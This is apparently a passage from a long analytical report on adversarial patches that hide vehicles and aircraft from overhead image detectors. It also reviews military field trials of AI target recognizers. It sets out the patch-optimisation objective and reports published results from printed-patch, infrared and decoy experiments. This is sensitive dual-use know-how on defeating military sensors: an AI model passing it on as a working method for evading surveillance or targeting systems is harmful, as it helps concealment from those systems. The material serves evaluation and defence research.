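The tests on MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR involved no deception. Other researchers have tried to deceive recognizers, mostly using camera images, by computing patterns that hide an aircraft or a car from a network that processes images taken from above. Most paste the pattern into a stored image. A few have printed it, laid it on or beside a vehicle and photographed the result from overhead, which is much closer to what an enemy would have to do.

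### How researchers compute a patch

These experiments attack detectors, which are networks that find and name objects in a large picture. A typical detector, such as those in the widely used YOLO family, proposes thousands of boxes and gives each one an objectness score between 0 and 1, which rises with the network's confidence that the box contains an object. It then reports the boxes that score above a threshold. To hide a car, a patch has to lower the score of every box around the car below that threshold.

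As in the attacks that alter a whole image, a program keeps the network's parameters fixed and adjusts pixels, but only those of the patch. It starts with random colours, pastes the patch onto the vehicles in an image, runs the detector and changes each pixel of the patch slightly in the direction that lowers the detector's score. It repeats this thousands of times with different images so that the finished patch should also work on vehicles that were not in those images.

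A real camera will never see the patch exactly as the program pasted it. Before each step, the program therefore gives the patch a random size, angle and brightness. The general objective is

minimize over *P*: average over *x* and *t* of *S*(*x*, *t*(*P*)) + *δ* × NPS(*P*) + *γ* × TV(*P*).

Here *P* is the patch, *x* an image and *t* a random change in the patch's position, size, angle or lighting. *S* is the highest objectness score in the image once the program has pasted in the changed patch. NPS, the non-printability score, measures how far the patch's colours are from printable ones. TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it favours smooth patterns that a distant camera can still capture. *δ* and *γ* are the weights on these two terms.

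Averaging changes which pattern the program selects. Suppose one pattern lowers a car's score to 0.1 at one exact size but only to 0.8 at four other sizes, and a second pattern lowers it to 0.4 at all five. The first averages 0.66 and the second 0.4, so the program selects the second, even though the first achieves the lowest score at a single size.

The smoothness term also makes a large difference. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, computed patterns for the ground around cars and tried several values of *γ* on screen. The patterns lowered the cars' objectness scores by an average of 33% with no smoothing and 81% with *γ* at 1. With *γ* at 40, the reduction was only 47% because the pattern had faded to almost a single colour.

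A patch can lie on the vehicle or on the ground next to it. A ground pattern can work because detectors use the surroundings as well as the object, much as radar networks use the grass around a tank. Parking on a prepared spot would also spare the driver from altering the vehicle.

A patch is a white-box attack on the detector used to compute it. Researchers imitate a black-box attack by trying the same patch on another detector.

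### Aircraft in stored images

*Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020) is by Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO, the Dutch defence ministry and three universities. They computed patches for YOLOv2 on about 2,200 overhead images of aircraft and tested them on another 850. Computing one patch took about 30 hours on a single graphics card.

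They measured the effect with average precision, which combines precision and recall across all thresholds into one figure. They counted whatever the detector found in the unaltered images as correct, so its score without a patch was 100% by definition. As a control, they also pasted in random patterns of the same size, because any sheet that covers part of an aircraft makes it harder to detect.

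| Patch | Width and height, as a share of the box around the aircraft | Average precision with a random pattern | Average precision with a computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, on the aircraft | 20% | 52.3% | 5.6% |
| Small, on the aircraft | 10% | 94.0% | 37.8% |
| Large, beside the aircraft | 20% | 99.0% | 83.3% |

The small patch gives the clearest evidence that the computed colours affect the detector. It covers 1% of the box, and a random pattern of that size has hardly any effect, so nearly all of the loss comes from the colours. On a fighter that fills a box of 15 by 10 metres, the patch would measure 1.5 by 1 metres. About half of the large patch's effect comes from simply covering part of the aircraft.

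Changes in size and colour weakened the patches. When the team shrank the large pattern to the small size, average precision was 24 points lower than with a random pattern, whereas the pattern computed at that size lowered it by 56 points. A less colourful version, meant to attract less attention, had a much weaker effect. Adhikari and colleagues did not print any of these patches, but they thought a printed one would probably work about as well, because the program had simulated changes in size, angle and contrast.

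YOLOv2 was unusually vulnerable to adversarial patches. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022) computed patches against ten detectors and tested every patch on every detector. The paper's summary reports drops in average precision of up to 87.86 points for white-box attacks and 85.48 for black-box attacks. Both figures come from YOLOv2 and are measured against its result with a random patch. Its average precision was 94.19% with the random patch, 6.33% with a patch computed on YOLOv2 itself, and 8.71% with one computed on the newer YOLOv5x. Other detectors lost much less, even in white-box attacks.

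| Detector | Random pattern on the aircraft | Computed pattern on the aircraft | Computed pattern beside the aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 94.2% | 6.3% | 20.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 81.4% | 32.9% | 30.3% |
| YOLOv3 | 95.1% | 59.2% | 64.5% |
| YOLOv5s | 95.2% | 63.6% | 60.7% |
| YOLOv5x | 96.6% | 73.9% | 62.7% |
| Swin Transformer | 89.1% | 73.6% | 57.9% |

A pattern beside the aircraft degraded detection more than one on top of it for seven of the ten detectors. All ten designs date from 2021 or earlier, so the table is weak evidence of how the newest detectors would perform.

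Keeping a detector's parameters secret gave uneven protection. Faster R-CNN did slightly worse against a patch computed on the Swin Transformer (29.6%) than against one computed on Faster R-CNN itself (32.9%). But patches computed on Faster R-CNN left YOLOv5x at 84.8%. An attacker who has to guess which detector the drone uses may therefore do very well or achieve almost nothing.

The benchmark also includes photographs of printed patches on model aircraft, taken from several angles and distances. In most of the pictures shown, the detector misses the aircraft or gives them low scores. The paper reports no success rate for these photographs, so they show that a printed patch can work on a model aircraft but not how often.

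### Infrared and radar images

In 2024, a TNO team tested a different kind of attack on images of military vehicles. *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, by Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, uses American video of nine vehicles driving in circles, including a T-72 tank and a pickup truck. Some of the recordings are in visible light and others in mid-wave infrared. They cover distances of 1,000 to 5,000 metres, and the team used those up to 4,500.

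The attack adds a faint pattern to every pixel of the video frame, including the sky. It changes no pixel by more than 8/255 of the brightness range, which is hard for an untrained viewer to notice. The team computed the pattern on two vehicles, a BMP-2 and a civilian sport utility vehicle, and tested it on the other seven. The figures are mean average precision, averaged over vehicle types, on a scale from 0 to 1.

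| Camera | Without the pattern | With the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared, day | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| Infrared, night | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| Visible light, day | 0.70 | 0.19 |

A pattern computed only on vehicles at 1,500 metres also worked at the other distances, where it cut the average from 0.55 to 0.07. Random noise of the same strength had practically no effect, as expected if the patterns work through many small coordinated changes. But the patterns did not carry over well between cameras. The one computed for daytime infrared reduced detection at night by 39% instead of 87%, and the one for visible light reduced infrared detection by 7% at most.

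The attacker has to alter the picture after the camera has taken it, so paint or netting cannot produce this effect. This requires breaking into the camera or its data link and obtaining the detector's parameters, which makes the experiment more relevant to computer security than to camouflage. Van Lier and colleagues call such an attack a worst case and consider it unlikely in a well-protected military system. An intruder with that much access might prefer to switch off the camera, although an operator would notice that sooner.

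A physical patch for an infrared camera would need areas that differ in temperature or in how strongly they emit heat, because the colours of ordinary ink matter little at those wavelengths. Some researchers have attacked infrared pedestrian detectors, but a person a few metres away is a much easier subject than a tank at 3,000 metres.

Most published attacks on radar recognizers alter stored images, such as those in MSTAR. To produce the same changes in the field, an enemy would have to place metal reflectors or absorbing material so that the echoes added up to the computed pattern. That pattern would change as the radar aircraft moved and other reflectors became dominant. A successful attack on stored radar images is therefore weaker evidence of a practical threat than a successful attack on photographs, which a printer can at least reproduce.

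### Printed patches on real cars

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) carried out one of the first tests of printed patches seen from above. They trained YOLOv3 on overhead photographs of cars, then attacked it at two sites: a side street seen from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and a car park seen from a drone at 60 metres. They took 780 pictures of the street and 500 of the car park to compute the patches, using the objective given above.

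The roof patch measured 1.19 by 0.84 metres. The ground version was three strips, each 3.2 by 0.2 metres, along three sides of the car. The team printed both on coated paper and filmed three cars with and without the patches. This table gives the fall in each car's average objectness score.

| Place and car | Roof patch, parked in sun | Roof patch, parked in shade | Roof patch, moving | Ground strips, parked in sun |
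|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street, grey car | 75% | 75% | 66% | 57% |
| Street, white car | 72% | 80% | 71% | 25% |
| Car park, grey car | 49% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Car park, white car | 25% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Car park, blue car | not tested | 79% | not tested | not tested |

A patch hides a car only if it lowers the detector's score below the detection threshold, which Du and colleagues set at 0.5 when preparing the images. On the street, the roof patches would reduce a car's normal score of 0.9 to between 0.18 and 0.31, well under that threshold. The white car in the car park would still score 0.67, so the detector would report it.

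Part of the effect may come simply from covering the roof. On screen, a random pattern on the roof lowered the scores by 29% on the street and by 51% in the car park. The paper gives no results for a printed random pattern. In the car park, the printed patch lowered the grey and white cars' scores by less than the random pattern did on screen, so those two results are weak evidence that the computed colours mattered. The street results are much stronger evidence, since all the roof patches there had more than twice the effect of the random pattern.

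The attackers in this experiment knew the detector's parameters and the camera's height, and had photographed the places where they would attack. The results rest on less than four minutes of video of the patched cars. The experiment shows that a printed patch can seriously weaken a detector at 40 to 60 metres under conditions that favoured the attackers.

### Ground patterns that lose their effect in print

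On screen, Du and colleagues' ground strips lowered scores on the street by 81%, compared with 71% for the roof patch. In print, the roof patch lowered them more than the strips did. Woo and Lee repeated the on-screen part five years later, apparently with the same street pictures, and found a similar gap, with reductions of 86% for the strips and 73% for the roof patch. Two strips, one on each side of the car, lowered scores by 67%.

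The table of printed results in Woo and Lee's paper cites Du and colleagues and matches their figures exactly, so it is not a second printed trial. Woo and Lee suggest that the reversal occurs because a roof patch moves with the car, while strips on the ground have to lie at the right distance from it. A small error in placing the strips, a change of viewpoint or a partly hidden strip changes the image that the detector was meant to receive. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by deliberately moving the strips.

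A second printed experiment, with different objects and detectors, supports the same conclusion. In *CBA*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested several attacks on model aircraft, including the patterns from the 2022 benchmark and a new one, the contextual background attack. For the new attack, the program masks out the aircraft and adjusts only the pixels around it. The team printed the resulting pattern on an office laser printer and stood the model on the sheet so that the pattern surrounded it.

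The table shows average precision for four detectors, each attacked with patterns computed on that detector. On screen, the detectors again score 100% by definition without a pattern.

| Detector | On screen, pattern beside the aircraft | Models, no pattern | Models, printed pattern beside the aircraft | Models, printed pattern all around |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 64.5% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 1.4% |
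| YOLOv5s | 60.7% | 90.1% | 83.4% | 10.2% |
| YOLOv5x | 62.7% | 90.9% | 89.6% | 5.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 30.3% | 99.6% | 96.8% | 26.4% |

The patterns beside the aircraft lost most of their effect in print. Faster R-CNN, which had dropped to 30% on screen, scored 97% against the printed version. The surrounding patterns worked far better in print than on screen. YOLOv3 and YOLOv5x detected almost nothing against the printed version, whereas YOLOv3 had kept an average precision of 75% on screen. But the two tests also placed these patterns differently. On screen, the program pasted them next to the aircraft, while in print the model aircraft stood in the middle of them.

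The surrounding pattern was again unpredictable as a black-box attack. A sheet computed on Faster R-CNN reduced another detector, SSD, from 99.6% to 3.7%, but reduced YOLOv5x only from 90.9% to 73.6%. A sheet computed on the old YOLOv2 had almost no effect on YOLOv5s.

The scale models also make the attack look easier than it would be at full size. A sheet surrounding a 15-metre fighter would have to be about 15 metres square, and ground crews would have to keep it flat, clean and correctly positioned under the aircraft. There is also far less haze between a camera and a nearby model than between a high-flying drone and a real aircraft. The experiment is good evidence that a detector can depend heavily on the ground right around an aircraft, but much weaker evidence that an air force could exploit this.

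### No effect in the desert

In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues got the opposite result from Du's group. Most of the team worked at RAND, an American research organisation that advises the armed forces. They used a drone to film a Jeep driving around a property in the California desert, with trees, sheds and other vehicles nearby. The drone flew mostly at about 120 metres but sometimes climbed, descended or swooped toward the Jeep.

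The team attacked four versions of Faster R-CNN. One was trained only on everyday photographs, and the other three were trained further on satellite images, aerial photographs of cars, or drone pictures of a Humvee in the desert. The researchers deliberately chose versions that did not closely fit the test site, because they expect many real users to run a lightly adapted detector in places its training images do not cover.

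The patches worked on screen. A small patch reduced the mean average precision of the detector trained on aerial photographs of cars from 0.45 to 0.19, and a large one reduced it to zero. Random patterns left it at 0.40 and 0.27. The researchers then printed patches on paper and fabric, attached some to the Jeep and laid others along its route. The main patches were 1.2 metres square. In 22 video sequences, the team found no frame in which a printed patch worked as intended.

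They made several checks to rule out a simple mistake. When they photographed the printed patches up close with a phone, the detector reported objects that weren't there, so printing had not destroyed the pattern. Patches pasted digitally into the desert footage also worked, so the desert background was not the cause.

Size was the most likely cause of the printed patches' poor results. The satellite images used to compute one patch had pixels 30 centimetres wide, so a patch of 160 by 160 pixels represented a square 48 metres across. The printed version was 40 times smaller. In one on-screen example, shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its size removed its effect completely. The team computed one patch while randomly varying its size from half to double, but it did no better in print.

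The attack also had a different aim. Du and colleagues minimized the objectness score, which hides the car, whereas Hartnett and colleagues used a method that maximizes the detector's total error, which can include reports of objects that do not exist. For the detector trained on the Humvee pictures, the small patch reduced mean average precision from 0.71 to 0.14, but average recall only from 0.77 to 0.74. The detector still found most of the vehicles but also produced many false alarms. Hartnett and colleagues recognized that such a patch on a Jeep's roof would draw attention to the Jeep. They put it there mainly as a convenient way to carry it past many backgrounds.

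### Why the printed trials disagree

| | Du and colleagues | Hartnett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Camera height | 40 and 60 metres | mostly about 120 metres, with climbs and descents |
| Pictures used to compute the patch | the places of the attack, from the same height | public collections and drone pictures from elsewhere |
| Simulated changes | size, angle, brightness, contrast and noise | none, except size for one patch |
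| Size on the ground | about the same in the simulation and in print | up to 40 times smaller in print |
| Aim of the computed pattern | lower the highest objectness score | raise the detector's total error |
| Result in print | scores fell by 25% to 80% | no effect in any frame |

The two trials differed in too many ways to show which difference mattered most. Their results are compatible, because one attacker prepared for a particular detector, place and height, while the other used a general-purpose patch in unfamiliar conditions.

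Distance sets a hard limit on both. A camera whose pixels each cover 15 centimetres of ground records Du's roof patch as about 8 pixels by 6, and a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels records it as about 4 by 3. The computed pattern was 200 pixels by 160, so nearly all its detail would disappear. A patch that works from 60 metres may be only a coloured smudge from orbit, although Du and colleagues presented their work as a warning about satellite images. A larger patch would help, but it would have to fit on the vehicle.

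The viewing angle also distorts the pattern. A camera looking down at 45 degrees sees a flat patch shortened to about 71% of its length in one direction. Du's program rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees either way but did not tilt it. The cameras on the street and over the car park stayed at a fixed height, which limited the problem. For a drone descending toward a moving Jeep, both angle and distance change from second to second.

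Printed colours differ from those on a screen, and sunlight changes them again. Du's objective included a term for printable colours, while the method used for the desert patches only kept pixel values within the normal range for an image. The desert sun also caused glare. In Du's car park, the same patch lowered the blue car's score by 79% in shade and the white car's by 25% in sun. Both the light and the car changed, so either could explain the difference.

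Simulating bad weather while computing the patch does not clearly help, because the result depends on the measure used. On Du's street, roof patches computed with simulated snow, rain and fog lowered the detector's scores by 60%, compared with 71% for those computed without. They did worse even when the test images had simulated weather. Woo and Lee also found that scores fell less with the extra step, and concluded that it was unnecessary. But their figures for mean average precision suggest that it made the attack stronger. The roof patch reduced the detector's mean average precision to 4.1% when computed with simulated weather and to 6.0% without, and the patterns on the ground showed the same order.

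Finally, a camera may not capture the whole patch. Trees and dust partly hid the Jeep during the desert trial, and a parked car can hide part of a strip from a camera filming from the side. Most of the on-screen experiments don't simulate this, because the program pastes the patch on top of everything else in the picture.

The patch's failure in the desert offers limited reassurance to anyone who has to approve a recognizer, because the test shows only that this one patch did not work. Testers usually have the recognizer's parameters and can find out the drone's route and altitude, so they could prepare an attack as carefully as Du's group did. A serious enemy with a captured drone might be able to do the same.

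### Patches or ordinary camouflage

Adhikari and colleagues concluded that patches are "a realistic alternative to traditional camouflage activities". Nets are awkward to use on large aircraft and ships, take time to put up and can leave a recognizable outline. A patch covers only a small part of the object, and one pattern worked on many types of aircraft. The argument depends on how the other side uses its images. If a detector searches the drone's footage and forwards only its detections to an analyst, the analyst never sees an aircraft that the detector misses, however conspicuous the patch on its wing.

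Hartnett and colleagues disagree. They argue that a patch poses a serious threat only if it works at least as well as simple camouflage or decoys, which armies already have and know how to use. They cite a familiar example from research on self-driving cars, in which an attacker could print a sticker that stops a car from recognizing a stop sign, but could also put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Similarly, a net or a shed hides a truck from people as well as from detectors, and the crew does not need to know which network the detector uses. The researchers found patches hard to make and ineffective, and judged that they were not a major threat to the kind of overhead detection they had tested.

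A patch may also reveal the vehicle it is meant to hide. Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, trained a detector to find patches instead of vehicles. It found ten older patches, including some by Adhikari's group, almost perfectly. Van Etten then computed 24 new patches for cars, vans, trucks and buses in drone pictures, making many of them partly transparent so that they would be less conspicuous. The new patches reduced the F1 score for detecting vehicles, which combines precision and recall, from 0.55 to an average of 0.38. But a patch detector found the patches with an average score of 0.68, so an army that used them would, on average, have made its vehicles easier to find.

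Two black-and-white patches were exceptions. One of them reduced the score for vehicles to 0.25, and the patch detector scored only 0.13 at finding it. Van Etten thinks this is because they looked very different from the ten patches the patch detector had trained on. Adding them to its training would probably help it find them, until someone designed another unfamiliar pattern. An enemy who knew about the patch detector could also use an adaptive attack, computing a patch that lowers the scores of both the vehicle detector and the patch detector. Or they could spread patches over empty fields, so that finding one no longer meant finding a truck. Van Etten tested patches only on screen, where they keep their full detail, so a patch detector might do worse on printed ones.

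The evidence so far favours ordinary concealment for an army that does not know its opponent's detector. Patches become more attractive when the army knows the detector, when the camera flies low on a predictable path, and when the object is too big to cover. But none of these researchers tested a camouflage net and a printed patch against the same detector in the same footage. Hartnett and colleagues left that comparison for later work, so the claim that nets are more reliable rests on the patches' poor results and on long military experience with nets, mostly against human observers.

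## Military trials and exercises with learned recognizers

Armed forces have tanks, firing ranges and soldiers who can play the enemy, so they can run trials that the patch researchers could not, but they publish very little about these trials. Most of what outsiders know comes from officers' remarks and reporters' interviews, which usually include a percentage or two but not the number of images, the threshold or the false alarm rate.

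### The Air Force recognizer that was confidently wrong

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described an experimental recognizer for surface-to-surface missiles. The news site Defense One published his account in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program first received data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle, then from one that looked for several missiles from almost straight above. With the second sensor's data, it was right about 25% of the time, but Simpson said it was "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

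The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once. A change of angle alone can reduce recognition this much in stored radar images, but Simpson did not separate the three causes. He also did not explain whether the 25% was the share of missiles found or the share of alarms that were right. The result is now five years old and comes from an experimental program. A 2026 Air Force Times article described the 25% as a score "in real conditions", which goes further than Simpson's account of a switch between two sensors.

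The program's high confidence would have let wrong answers past a common safeguard, which is to send every answer below some confidence, say 0.8, to a human analyst. Suppose the program gave 100 answers with an average confidence of 0.9. About 90 should have been right, but only 25 were. Because no score can exceed 1, at most half of the answers could have been below 0.8. Even if all 50 of those were wrong, another 25 wrong answers would have passed without review.

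Developers can correct overconfidence by dividing the network's class scores by a constant before softmax turns them into probabilities. They choose the constant so that stated confidence matches the share of correct answers on held-back images. With scores of 4, 1 and 0 for tank, truck and missile launcher, dividing by 2 lowers the top probability from 94% to 74%, though the answer is still "tank". This would probably not have helped Simpson's program, because the correction is only reliable if the held-back images resemble those the weapon meets in use. If they had come from the first sensor, where the program did well, the correction would have been small, and the program's confidence would have stayed high on images from the second sensor.

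Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. Defense One noted that collecting more data to fix this is harder for an air force than for a maker of self-driving cars, because Chinese and Russian missiles are harder to photograph from many angles than pedestrians.

### Project Maven and human analysts

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to have computers search drone video for objects. Its algorithms now feed the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that every US combatant command uses. The programme has produced more public accuracy figures than any other, though they come from different years, places and kinds of imagery.

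| Setting | Share correct | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East, 2017, after a few days | about 60% | UAS Vision, reprinting Defense One |
| The same trial, just over a week in | about 80% | UAS Vision |
| Tanks, in various kinds of imagery | about 60%, against 84% for soldiers | The Kyiv Independent's *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, citing Bloomberg |
| Tanks in snow | 30% | the same |
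| Philippines | 30% or lower | Katrina Manson, interviewed by The Wire China |
| Ukraine, before retraining | 10% to 30% | the same |

The first two rows are historical, but they show that the developers knew from the start that a new location would cause problems. A Pentagon general quoted by IBTimes UK said a site might have more scrub, fewer buildings or unfamiliar animals, so the team had to refine the algorithm during its first five days there.

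The comparison with soldiers dates from 2024. Air Force Times repeats it, but applies the 60% and 84% to objects in general and attributes the fall to below 30% to bad weather or poor visibility. Both versions come from Bloomberg, so they count as one report. Manson, who wrote a book on Maven, is a Bloomberg reporter and also wrote its magazine story on the system. Much of the public evidence therefore depends on one journalist's sources.

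It is also unclear what "correct" means in these figures. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson describes Maven's early trials in Somalia. The algorithm judged each video frame separately, so the marks around objects flickered on and off, and the analysts soon stopped using it. An algorithm that finds a truck in 60% of frames scores 60% if testers count frames, but it may score close to 100% if they count trucks found at least once in ten seconds. None of the published figures includes a false alarm rate, although an early complaint in Somalia was that the algorithm picked up everything.

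According to Manson, Maven's staff struggled to measure accuracy because they had no human baseline. They also argued that comparing algorithms with people was unfair, since an algorithm can search far more ground. The argument has some merit. An analyst who has time for 10 images with one tank in each and finds 84% of the tanks would find about 8. An algorithm that searches 100 such images and finds 60% of the tanks would find 60, which a person could then check. But this works only if there are few enough false alarms to check, and in snow the algorithm would find half as many tanks.

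Manson told The Wire China that in Ukraine the algorithms at first could not recognize tanks, or tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off. The Americans gathered satellite images of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv and had the companies retrain their algorithms. The scores then began to recover, though Manson gave no final figure. Retraining can evidently repair some of the damage from distribution shift, but it takes time in the opening days of a war.

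The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's imagery work in 2023, gives a more favourable account. Its web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists among the agency's achievements "improving the accuracy of our models to meet or exceed human" performance in detection, classification and tracking, but gives no scores or test conditions. The claim may be true of some models and objects without contradicting the figures for tanks in snow. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the agency has also accredited two image-recognition models, one of them Maven's, against its own formal criteria.

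Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology interviewed soldiers and contractors who had developed the Maven Smart System through the Army's Scarlet Dragon exercises, which range from simulations to live fire at practice targets. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), she reports that soldiers saw an algorithm get worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. She also reports that about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. This comparison shows a large gain in efficiency but not how often the algorithms mistook something else for a target. Probasco left out the system's details because it was in operational use.

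### Eight Marines and a cardboard box

The best-known trial against people trying to avoid detection took place under Squad X, a DARPA programme. Its researchers wanted a machine that could warn an infantry squad of approaching people. They trained the detector for six days on Marines walking around in front of it. On the seventh day, any Marine who could touch the machine undetected would win.

*Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, published by Task & Purpose in early 2023, describes a test in which all eight Marines got past the camera. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked behind a fir tree that he had stripped and held in front of him. The story comes from *Four Battlegrounds*, a book by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who heard it from Phil Root, a DARPA official. Root was well placed to know, since DARPA (2019)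 names him as the manager of Squad X in its account of a field test with Marines in California. Still, this is an official's recollection in someone else's book, and Scharre cautioned that it did not show what AI could do by 2023.

The Marines knew that the detector had learned from people walking, so they made themselves look like something else. They didn't need any computation or access to the detector's parameters. This was distribution shift that an opponent caused deliberately, within a day and with materials at hand.

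The detector missed all eight Marines, but eight attempts are too few to show that its detection rate was close to zero. If it had a 31% chance of spotting each Marine, and the attempts were independent, all eight would still get through about one time in twenty. The two pairs moved together, so there may have been only six separate attempts, in which case a 39% chance of detection would give the same odds. The published story also gives no result for Marines who simply walked up on the seventh day, so nobody can tell how much of the failure came from the tricks and how much from a poor detector.

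### DARPA's work on deliberate deception

DARPA has also paid for research on computed attacks. In 2019 it announced GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception). The programme aimed to explain why learned systems are vulnerable, develop defences that work against broad classes of attack instead of one attack at a time, and build a way to test such defences.

In December 2021 DARPA opened several of GARD's tools to outside researchers. Armory is a test bed that runs a chosen attack against a chosen defence under fixed settings, so that another laboratory can repeat the result. It can draw its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that IBM started. A third tool, APRICOT, is a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places. The patches target detectors of everyday objects, so results on them are only indirect evidence of how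 a detector would perform on a tank seen from a drone.

These tools address a weakness of the published experiments, in which each team tests its own patch in its own way. However, they can run only the attacks that someone has programmed, and those don't include physical tricks such as somersaulting.

SABER, or Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness, is a later DARPA programme that moves from laboratory models to systems close to military use. In 2025 DARPA made public its plan to build a red team, a group that plays the enemy, and have it attack autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft in operational settings. The planned methods include tampering with training data, placing physical patches and stealing a copy of the model. This kind of test is much closer to what a certifying authority would need than another benchmark of stored images. The plan contains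 no results. Once the red team has some, DARPA will have good reason to keep the most useful ones secret, because an enemy could use a list of successful attacks on a fielded system to repeat them.

### Army exercises in 2025

In November 2025, the US Army's 4th Infantry Division added aided target recognition to its tests of Next Generation Command and Control, a prototype network that links sensors, commanders and guns. The division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, told reporters that it had spent a week training the models on "hulks out in the impact area", meaning old vehicles used for target practice (Breaking Defense, *'That's a tank'*, 2025). ExecutiveGov's *Army Deploys AI to Identify Tanks in Next-Gen C2 Prototype Experiments* reports that the system worked on single targets and that a test with several at once was still to come.

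The exercise apparently used the same range, and perhaps the same wrecks, for training and testing. The MSTAR test has the same main weakness, since its training and test images show the same vehicles on similar ground. Wrecks also don't move and have no crew to hide them. The exercise is a reasonable check that an alarm can get from a sensor to the people who fire, but it is weak evidence that the models can recognize a tank elsewhere. The week of training is also interesting, because a unit that can retrain its models that quickly can adapt them to local ground, if it can get pictures of the enemy's vehicles there.

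Most other disclosures from that year are announcements. The U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (2025) reports that Army researchers want to add aided recognition to small drones because soldiers now search the video by eye. Breaking Defense's *BAE to debut AI-powered target recognition on Bradley, AMPVs* (2025) reports that the arms maker BAE Systems planned to bring its own recognizer to two exercises, mounted on Bradley fighting vehicles and AMPVs, a newer armoured carrier.

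### Drones that finish the attack themselves

A small attack drone normally needs a radio link to its pilot until it hits, but jamming can cut that link in the last few hundred metres. With automatic terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target on the video, and software then tracks it and steers the drone toward it without the link. Because the pilot has already decided what the object is, the software only has to follow it, which is easier than recognizing it.

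This distinction matters for the success rates that Ukrainian developers and analysts have published. According to Euromaidan Press' *Forbes: Ukrainian AI drones claim 80% hit rate*, developers claim that their drones hit 80% of the time, but the commander of a National Guard drone unit reported mixed results from his own field tests. A hit rate reflects the combined effect of navigation, jamming, tracking and steering, so a drone could reach 80% without being able to tell a tank from a plywood copy, as long as the pilot chose the right target.

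Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (2025) reported a finding by Kateryna Bondar, in a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, that AI-guided drones often need only one or two attempts per target instead of eight or nine. Euromaidan Press puts losses to jamming at half or more. If the figure were exactly half, ending those losses would double the success rate and cut the number of drones needed per target to four or five. The rest of the gain would have to come from something else, such as steadier steering or easier targets.

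Recognition does worse when no pilot chooses the target. In the 2026 article that Air Force Times carried, Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged. He thought it effective in large offensives, where targets are in the open. To protect civilians, an operator at his company always gives the command to strike. Every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to the reporter described the same practice. Matviyuk sells such systems and wants to make them more autonomous, so he has little reason to understate how well they work. But his figure is an estimate from experience, with no published count to support it.

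American efforts have also had trouble. Manson told the podcast host Jon Bateman that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the autonomous attack drones she had investigated. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses a project that retrained Maven algorithms to find Chinese warships. An algorithm recognized a Chinese destroyer in a 2025 demonstration for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Late deliveries and the difficulty of fitting the software to different makers' drones held the project back, so recognition was only part of the problem. Manson also told Hendrix that sea spray on a drone boat's lens could make the algorithm lose track of a ship, even without an enemy decoy.

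### Secrecy and missing denominators

Two recent publications draw opposite conclusions from this record. SCSP, an American think tank on technology and security, argues in *Sensing the Threat* (2026) that computer vision has matured and that slow institutions are now the obstacle to using it for imagery analysis. Browne, Harp and two colleagues argue in *Ready, Fire, Aim* (2025) that autonomous combat aircraft face problems of perception, scarce data and deception that money may not solve. All four are Air Force officers, and three trained or work as test pilots.

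The best example for advocates of military AI is DARPA's AlphaDogfight trials, in which an AI agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. The agent received its opponent's exact position, speed and direction at every moment, so the trials did not test recognition. Advocates and critics also disagree partly because they have different jobs in mind. An analyst can discard a false alarm in a satellite image, but an aircraft fighting alone may have to act on it.

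Public data cannot show how often learned recognizers fail in trials. The Pentagon has for years exempted Maven from reporters' freedom of information requests, and the programme's budget is classified, as Lawfare notes. The few public results are not a random sample. Simpson and Root told their stories as warnings, while companies and programme offices prefer to announce successes. If a force runs 200 trials and its officers describe the two most memorable failures, the true failure rate could be 1% or 60%.

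One well-described failure is enough to refute a general claim. Simpson's account shows that a recognizer's high confidence can't be relied on after a change of sensor and angle, and the Marines' trial shows that deceiving a detector doesn't take expertise. An outsider would need the number of attempts, the conditions of each and the scoring rule to work out how often such failures happen. The Marines' trial comes closest to providing these, with eight attempts and a clear rule for winning, but the published story describes the methods used in only five of them.

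## Observations from war: decoys, paint and mannequins

A war produces far more attempts at deception than any exercise, but it has no range officer to record which ones worked. After bombing Serbian forces in Kosovo in 1999, NATO could not establish how many of its bombs had fallen on decoys, even though it controlled the ground and sent investigators to count what its pilots had hit.

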